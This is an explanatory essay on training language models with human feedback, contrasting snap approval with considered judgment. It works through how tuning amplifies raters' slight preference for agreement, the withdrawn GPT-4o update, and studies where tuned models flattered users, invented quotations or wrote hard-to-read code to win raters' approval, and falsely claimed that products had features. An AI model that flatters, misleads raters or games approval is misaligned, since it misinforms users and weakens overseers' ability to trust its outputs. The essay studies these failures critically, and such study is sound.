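# Immediate Approval and Considered Judgment as Training Targets for Pluralistic AI

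## Two judgments a model can be trained to satisfy

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that first learn to continue text from a vast body of writing. At that stage a model can produce both good and bad answers, and its developers use human judgments to do much of the work of steering it towards the ones people want. People mark the answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. These people, called *raters* here, may be paid annotators, users of the product or members of a panel. Most raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it. Some researchers now ask what would change if raters judged later, knew more, or first heard from people who disagree with them. The question is hardest for a model that serves a public that disagrees about what a good answer is.

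Suppose a nurse with two children tells a chatbot that she will resign on Friday and put her savings of $60,000 into a café with her sister. She says her mind is made up and asks what the chatbot thinks. The chatbot could congratulate her on her courage and offer to draft the resignation letter. Or, before offering to draft the letter, it could point out that she hasn't mentioned a lease, that $60,000 may not keep a café open through a slow first winter, and that the hospital might grant her unpaid leave.

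If the app asks her to choose on the spot, she may well choose the congratulations. There is some evidence for expecting this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the preprint of that study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received the affirming kind of answer rated it higher in quality, trusted the model more and were likelier to say they would come back. (The experiments dealt with quarrels between people, so the step to cafés is a guess.)

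A week later the nurse has read the lease and talked to her sister, and she may be glad that somebody brought up the winter. But people don't always favour caution on reflection. If she had done the sums months ago and the hospital had already refused her leave, she learned nothing from the warnings and would still prefer the congratulations.

### How a judgment becomes behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and tuning the language model to score well on the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

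Developers usually first train the model on example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Then the model writes two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks one. In the nurse's case, the rater would see the congratulations and the warnings side by side. Some interfaces also let the rater mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the others.

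Raters can't read every answer a model will write, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to estimate, as a single number, how much raters would like a given answer to a request. In the tuning stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because unchecked tuning tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. If raters prefer congratulations in thousands of cases like the nurse's, the reward model will score congratulations highly, and the tuned model will congratulate people even on plans that no rater saw.

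A model can also be trained on reactions to single answers rather than choices between two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which hearts were over-represented and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would earn one. They then tuned a language model on that score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. With the heavier of the two weights they tried for the heart score, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, and the model also began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

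Very little in this training process depends on the circumstances in which the rater judged. The nurse's verdict has the same form whether she gives it after ten seconds or a week, and a reward model can learn from either. But Lambert explains that preference data works best when it concerns answers from the current model or a closely related one. In practice, a judgment that takes two months to form may therefore arrive after the model has stopped producing that sort of answer.

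### Where the two judgments differ

*Immediate approval*, or snap approval, is a judgment that a rater gives on first reading, without added information, discussion or knowledge of consequences. A *considered judgment* is one that a rater forms after receiving relevant information, having time to reflect and hearing opposing reasons. The two differ in several ways, each of which can vary separately.

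The app could ask the nurse for a second rating after a week's holiday in which she never thought about the café, so that only time had passed. Or it could show her, before her first rating, how many new cafés close within two years, which would give her information without a delay. If she rates the answer once the café has been open for six months, she gives a *hindsight rating*, a judgment made when the real or simulated consequences are known. That rating draws on evidence no briefing could have supplied, but it also reflects a good deal of luck. For example, roadworks outside the door could sink the café and make the congratulations look worse than they were. She might also talk the plan over with a few strangers, one of whom used to run a restaurant, and hear reasons she would not have looked for on her own.

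A small study shows why it helps to keep these two judgments apart. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot answers immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Where ratings of trust changed, 32 fell and 8 rose. Participants attributed their revisions mostly to what had happened in between. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, until a colleague explained that the policy no longer existed. Eight people are too few to settle anything, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant shift. But their accounts suggest that a delay matters largely because people check things and try things out during it, so a developer who added only the delay might gain little.

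The choice of who judges also matters. Han and colleagues replaced expert annotators with users for one of their reward models, because annotators who work from guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. That worry is reasonable, and hearts do come from the people the chatbot serves, but they are also about as immediate as a judgment can get. Lambert reports an opposing doubt, inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that perhaps the person who wrote the request should not rate the answers, because of the pull towards sycophancy. A stranger has less reason than the nurse to want to hear that her plan is brave, but doesn't know how much she hates her job or whether her husband's salary could cover the mortgage.

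Raters also do not necessarily behave as they would in private. Earlier studies found that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examines whether they do so by intuition or by calculation.

A *mini-public* can also make the judgment. This is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to be roughly representative, who learn about an issue and discuss it. In a *deliberative poll*, which a later section describes, organisers survey such a group before and after it does this. The table compares this approach with the methods above.

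| Method | When the rater judges | Added information | Consequences known | Discussion | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart on a message (Han and colleagues) | At once | None | No | None | The user |
| Choice between two answers (Lambert) | At once | Usually only instructions for rating | No | None | Often a paid annotator |
| Follow-up rating (Gebreegziabher and colleagues) | About two days later | Whatever the user has found out | Sometimes | None arranged | The user |
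| Deliberative poll | After the discussions | Balanced briefing, answers from experts | Usually not | Yes | Citizens chosen by lot |

The follow-up rating and the deliberative poll could both arguably be called "considered", but they have little in common. In a follow-up rating, the judge is the person who has to live with the decision, and they may have seen some of its results. A deliberative poll adds opposing reasons and asks people who won't have to live with the decision. Showing that one of them improves a model would be little evidence that the other does.

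AI companies already describe their aims partly in the language of reflection. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, accepts a user's reliance on the model if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice about a model update it had just withdrawn, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These are different standards. A company can measure long-term satisfaction by asking people later, and people can be satisfied without hearing any opposing view. What someone *would* endorse is hypothetical, and closer to what philosophers call an informed-preference theory, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if suitably informed and rational.

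In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), "deliberative" refers to a model reasoning over written safety rules before it answers, not to people deliberating before they judge.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. If the nurse's plan is sound, congratulating her is correct, not sycophantic. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, states that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. This rule provides a useful check for sycophancy. If the model would have mentioned the lease had the nurse sounded doubtful, it should also mention it when she sounds certain.

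The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 failed in roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged "impulsive actions". OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. It released the update partly because users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

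*Manipulation* is changing what people believe or want by means that bypass or mislead their reasoning. Anthropic defines it in much the same way, and counts evidence, sound argument and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion as legitimate. A sycophantic answer can make the nurse surer of what she already believes, while a manipulative one would change what she believes or wants, for example by inventing a rival buyer for the premises so that she signs before she has time to think. Flattery can also manipulate her, so sycophancy and manipulation overlap.

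A discouraging answer can also be manipulative. A chatbot could frighten the nurse out of a sensible plan with a few hand-picked stories of bankruptcy, and a rater with no other information might mistake that for prudence.

### Three ways to answer people who disagree

The nurse can look up whether the lease lets her leave after a year, but reasonable people disagree about whether it is irresponsible for a parent to risk the family's savings on a business. *Pluralistic behaviour* is behaviour that takes account of such disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

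An *Overton* answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The nurse might read: "Many people would say that savings belong to the household first, and that you should risk only what your children will never need. Others think a parent may take a real chance on work she loves, as long as the family could recover from losing the money." Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which views to include, and choosing badly can create false balance.

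A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a view that somebody specifies. If the nurse asks for advice on the basis that her family puts security before ambition, the model might reply, "Then keep your hospital job until the café has earned enough to cover its rent for a year." Another user could specify a different view and get different advice.

A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as a particular population would. If 60% of adults in the nurse's country would call her plan irresponsible and 40% would not, then across a hundred separate conversations the model would reply "Yes, it is irresponsible" about sixty times and "No, it isn't" about forty. This is odd as advice, because the answer the nurse gets depends on chance. It makes more sense for the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, such as simulating a population or trying out a survey.

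Choosing a form doesn't settle whose views the model should represent, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat as a separate decision in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that gives each group the other's opinions still matches the overall 50-50 split exactly.

The form also leaves open which kind of judgment the model should learn from. Sorensen and colleagues expect Overton answers to encourage "deliberation over spontaneous judgement", so such an answer might help the nurse think. She might not give it a heart, though, and they observe that RLHF will push a model towards Overton answers only so far as users prefer them. A distributional model could match the public's views either before or after deliberation. If the share who call the plan irresponsible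 fell from 60% on first hearing to 45% after a weekend of briefing and argument, the developers would have to choose which figure the model should match.

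## How training on immediate approval rewards agreement

If 55% of raters prefer one answer to another, RLHF in its usual form may well produce a model that almost always gives the preferred answer. It does not reproduce the 55% split. So if raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model can develop a strong habit of agreeing.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose the nurse pastes in the café's lease and adds that at least she can walk away after a year. She has misread the lease, which runs for five years. The model might give an agreeable answer (A), that the early exit makes the plan much safer, or a corrective answer (B), that the lease has a five-year term.

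Standard RLHF handles raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on their scores:

> P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, r(A) and r(B) are the *rewards* of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. The formula implies that the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

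Then comes tuning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the usual objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

> average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small β lets the model change a lot for a little extra reward.

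With only two possible answers, the best solution is easy to find. Let p₀ be the probability that the starting model gives answer A, and p the probability after tuning. Raising p slightly adds reward in proportion to the gap r(A) − r(B). It also adds to the penalty, in proportion to β times the distance that the log-odds of A have already moved. The gain and the cost balance when

> p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

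In other words, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.4, so the trained model tells the nurse what she wants to hear about 88% of the time. If 45% of raters had preferred the agreeable answer instead of 55%, the gap would be −0.20 and the share would fall to about 12%. A ten-point change among the raters therefore changes the model's share by 76 points, because the gap is divided by β. With β at 1, the same 55% of raters would produce a model that agrees exactly 55% of the time.

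Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". Without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. They show that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which reduced their measure of mismatch by about 29% on one model and 41% on another.

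This exaggeration does not depend on raters judging quickly. In the nurse example, 60% of the public called the plan irresponsible on first hearing, and 45% did after a weekend of discussion. If people choose the answer that matches their view, then by the same arithmetic a model trained on the first judgments calls the plan irresponsible 98% of the time, and a model trained on the second does so 12% of the time. Considered judgments may move the model in a better direction, but tuning will exaggerate them too. A developer who wants a distributional model needs a different objective as well as different raters.

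These figures assume that there are only two answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that tuning has reached its optimum, and that nothing else about the answers earns reward. In practice, developers also reward accuracy and safety, and they often stop tuning before it reaches the optimum. The value of 0.1 for β is also arbitrary, because the result depends on the size of β relative to the scale of the rewards. Bradley-Terry also treats raters as one population with fixed preferences, whereas Lambert points out that preferences drift, possibly even while someone labels a long series of examples. The 88% therefore illustrates how much tuning can amplify raters' preferences and is not a forecast for any real model.

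### When tuning makes a model more sycophantic

A real model can word its agreement or its correction in many ways, and some wordings score better than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends the calculation to that case. It measures sycophancy as how often a model endorses a false belief the user has expressed. This definition covers the misread lease but not the question of whether a parent may risk the family's savings, where nobody can mark either view as false.

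Their condition divides all the answers the untuned model might give to a request into those that agree with the false belief and those that don't. It then compares the average of exp(reward / β) in the two groups, with answers weighted by their probability under the untuned model. Tuning raises sycophancy on that request exactly when the average is higher for the agreeing group. This is because tuning multiplies the probability of every answer by its own exp(reward / β) and then rescales the results to add up to one, so the group with the larger average multiplier gains share. If the untuned model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify. In the two-answer example, a model that starts at 1% agreement ends at about 7%.

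For very gentle tuning, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Under strong tuning, the highest-scoring answers come to dominate. For example, a model might have one corrective answer and ten agreeing ones available, and start out equally likely to correct or agree. Nine of the agreeing answers are tactful, and 55% of raters prefer each of them to the correction. The tenth is so gushing that only 1% prefer it. The average reward for agreeing is then about 0.28 below that for correcting. Weaker tuning (β = 3) slightly lowers the rate of agreement. Stronger tuning (β = 0.1) drops the gushing answer and keeps the tactful ones, so agreement rises to 87%, even though a developer who looked only at average rewards would have expected it to fall.

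The reward gap can only come from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since a choice between two agreeing answers doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues stress that this bias favours whatever the user believes rather than a particular side of a debate. So a developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of requests from people with opposite opinions, because the reward model could learn to favour agreement with both.

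The researchers tested how often real reward models meet the condition by adding pressure from the user to factual questions, such as a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

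This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. It also means optimising harder made the model more truthful on most of these questions, so "RLHF causes sycophancy" is too crude a summary, at least for questions with checkable answers.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop tuning from raising the rate of agreement. In the lease example, a penalty of 0.20 lowers that rate from 88% back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced. The correction should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned from tuning.

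But a model that agrees with a user's misreading of a lease half the time is still a bad adviser. The method also needs a detector for agreement, and tuning may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers have not yet trained a model with their version of the penalty. A more serious problem for a model that serves a divided public is that someone must first decide that the user's belief is false. The penalty would therefore never apply if the model told the cautious parent that savings are sacred and the bold one that children need brave parents.

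### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had the same problem, in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The thumbs signal was one of several changes in the update, which also involved memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. But OpenAI tunes its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, so adding a new signal can reduce the influence of the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

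Diluting the main signal only slightly might be enough to make a model agree more often than it corrects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores correcting the nurse 0.20 higher than agreeing with her, and the thumbs signal scores agreeing 0.60 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.04 in favour of correcting her, and a model that starts out equally likely to do either, trained with β at 0.1, agrees about 40% of the time. At 30% of the weight, the gap is 0.04 in favour of agreeing, and the model agrees about 60% of the time.

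OpenAI published neither the actual weights it used nor a test that isolates the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also suspects that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. The incident therefore supports the idea that training on immediate feedback can make a model flatter users, but we can't tell from it how much the thumbs signal contributed.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the model's sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test with a small group of users and judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. Those measures largely capture immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win it was bound to do well on them. Expert testers had misgivings, mostly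 about tone and style, but OpenAI launched the model anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Since then, OpenAI has said that it will treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. Most of these changes concern checks on a finished model. OpenAI added little about training itself to its promise on long-term satisfaction, except that it would refine its techniques.

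### How much raters really favour agreement

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that raters lean towards agreement. Early evidence for this came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In an existing dataset of human choices, they also found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. When they optimised Claude 2 harder against a model of those preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased. Those assistants are long out of date, but the study made human feedback the leading suspected cause of sycophancy.

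More recent work weakens that case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes into account that agreement is often warranted. In about 42,000 interactions, an AI grader judged whether the user's claim was sound and rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-point scale. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set.

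They studied three collections of preferences. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own requests to two models and vote. Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by people in five countries, and its creators designed it to capture differences in values. (Three of the study's authors also worked on Community Alignment, which comes out of the comparison best.)

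The first four columns of figures below come from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those figures using the Bradley-Terry and tuning formulas, again with an even start and β = 0.1.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Agreeable answer's win rate when the two differ | Its share after idealised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
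| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% | 97% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% | 97% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% | 73% |

The gaps look modest partly because in many pairs, both responses were equally agreeable. A reward model learns nothing about agreeableness from those pairs, so the calculation leaves them out. Among the remaining pairs, the preference for the more agreeable response is 59% in two of the datasets, above the hypothetical 55%. In principle, even the 1.5-point gap in Community Alignment would be enough to move an even split to 73%.

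There are good reasons to doubt that they do so in practice. The agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more helpful in other ways, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was warranted. For sound factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. If a reward model learned to favour agreement only in those cases, stronger tuning would do no harm.

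The datasets all record people's choices on reading the answers, but they differ widely in the more telling cases, where the user was wrong. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Tuning on Chatbot Arena would therefore push a model towards flattery in the situations where flattery does most harm, while tuning on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it.

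How the data was collected may explain part of it. The person voting in Chatbot Arena usually wrote the request, so a user with a mistaken belief also grades the answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes sycophancy worse, because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. An independent rater won't always share the user's mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that people asked to compare models may pick what they personally like, while participants in a study of values may think more about what is appropriate. But the datasets also differ in their requests and answers, and nobody has yet tested these explanations by giving the same pairs of answers to both kinds of rater.

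A favourable average could also mislead. If a dataset consists mostly of sound claims and raters rightly prefer agreement, a reward model that can't tell sound claims from unsound ones may learn to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on any of the three datasets, so how often it happens is unknown.

Other research gives reason to take the worry seriously, though not especially for flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared which versions reward models and people chose. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The trained models favored jargon far more than the people in the new comparison did. Reward models can thus exaggerate a faint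 pattern in their training data before tuning begins. For sycophancy, however, the reward models' overall preference was close to that of people, who chose the flattering version about half the time. AI chatbots acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

So replacing hurried humans with AI judges may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such judges affect a model in training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they had an AI write one set of scoring guidelines that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. They then trained separate copies of a small model on each set. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to favour the opposites. After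 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points.

Training steadily amplified the bias, but the resulting difference (39.9% against 36.9%) is far smaller than the swings in the table. The comparison is loose because the researchers didn't measure a reward gap to put into the formula, and they chose the values to produce an effect. With values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, the result suggests that a small bias need not grow out of control during tuning.

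### Convincing a rater who has no time to check

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. This can happen even when they have no preference for agreement and the user hasn't expressed a belief. A rater with three minutes to check a long document will reward answers that look right, so a model can learn to make its answers look right without making them correct.

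The best-known experiment on this is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tuned small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. People judged the answers, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more if they judged correctly. The share of answers these judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after tuning, although the answers were barely more accurate.

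Wrong answers in particular had become more convincing. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Raters' comments suggested that the tuned models persuaded them by inventing quotations or picking out misleading ones, and by building consistent arguments for false conclusions. The models' faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

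But the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that its code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and may learn to sound convincing instead.

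Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and the full text, letting the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the programming task, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training. Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

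That reply has some merit, although it doesn't vindicate the original figures. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other improvements, the model learned to do little better than guess. This suggests that whether approval is worth training on depends on access to the evidence, which supports using informed raters. But the rerun gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, so it can't show how much the reward model's access contributed on its own.

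In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in an AI shopping assistant that could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. They tuned a small model to satisfy customers immediately, then measured how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, tuning raised the rate of such claims from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

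The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Those estimates changed much less than its claims did. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them. The setting encourages deception because the customer can't check anything before giving a rating. A customer who rated the assistant after unpacking the product would give a different rating, and a later section describes attempts to train on such hindsight ratings.

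In a small experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found little evidence that people can sense when an argument is false. AI assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones, and those that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive than those that hadn't.

What a rater sees alongside an answer seems to affect their judgment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers, half of them wrong, and measured what share of the answers they accepted were incorrect. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. The error rate among accepted answers was lowest when people saw an answer's merits and demerits together. The session took about 20 minutes, so raters may get at least some of the benefit of opposing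 reasons without a long delay.

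## How ratings change once people have acted or reflected

The cleanest test of whether people judge an AI answer differently after acting on it would have them rate it when they first read it and again after they act. A comparison group would rate the same answer twice without acting in between, because ratings can change even when nothing has happened. Research so far has used only parts of this design. One very large study includes people who seem to have acted, but has only one rating from each. A very small study has both ratings but no comparison group.

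### Approval before and after regret

The large study concerns Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude had *disempowered* a user. By this they mean that a conversation left someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. (Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.)

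A transcript rarely shows what a user truly believes or values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have such an effect. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, for beliefs, value judgments and actions. On the scale for beliefs, letting a small factual error pass counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. Grades on the other two scales depend on how far the user lets the AI judge or decide for them. The nurse's conversation would get a low grade if she asked Claude's opinion but kept her own, and a higher one if she repeatedly asked whether a good mother would open a café and let Claude decide. More than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient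 test because the scale has only four levels.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales. When beliefs were at risk, Claude most often validated what the user already thought and seldom made something up.

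In a few conversations, users gave signs that the harm had actually happened. For example, some reported sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

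| What was at stake | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The lower two rows support asking people later less strongly than they appear to. Users liked having Claude decide for them, and those who seemed to have acted on its advice and regretted it gave poor ratings, but these are different people, each rating once. The AI grader also counted expressions of regret as a sign of harm, so it selected the second group's conversations partly because the users were unhappy. Someone who sent Claude's message and was glad of it would not be in this group. We therefore can't use the low ratings to estimate how often people who act on such advice come to regret it.

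The top row is more troubling because users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them were still more satisfied than average. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or lost money, and most kept their false beliefs. The researchers identified these cases partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which could also inflate approval. Users who later realized the belief was false may never have returned to say so.

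Even so, these cases show that people don't always revise their opinion of an answer after acting on it and living with the results. The nurse will discover the true length of her lease when she tries to leave, but a man who believes, with Claude's encouragement, that his colleagues are plotting against him may take their growing coldness as proof. If a developer asked him to rate the answer six months later, he might rate it highly even though it misled him.

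### Whether the preference reached a reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model (which they call a preference model) rated these answers highly, as users did. They used 360 invented conversations in which the user sought validation or asked what to do, chosen because they tended to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then took the answer the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers, to imitate increasingly strong tuning.

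The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. It could have raised or lowered that share, as the researchers showed by also testing one selector that always picked a disempowering answer and another that always avoided one.

This is mildly reassuring, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have suggested a stronger effect. So it may matter how directly those ratings feed into training, as they did in the GPT-4o update. The AI that labelled the answers was not very reliable. It sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed alike, or treated the same advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". The researchers therefore caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

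### The same people, two days later

In their browser-extension study, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked the same people to rate the same answers twice. Over two weeks they captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received a follow-up rating. The email that prompted the second rating had to be on the same topic as the conversation and share enough words with it. An email about a hotel suggests that someone has booked a trip, but the researchers couldn't be sure that a participant had acted. About 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework, so the study provides little evidence about advice on jobs or marriages.

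| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

People mostly rated the answers worse the second time on all five qualities, including harmfulness, where a higher rating is worse. The p-value is the probability of seeing a shift at least this large if nothing had really changed, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Only the shift in trust meets that threshold, and only narrowly. Even if nothing had changed, five independent tests would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction for running five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which the shift in trust does not meet.

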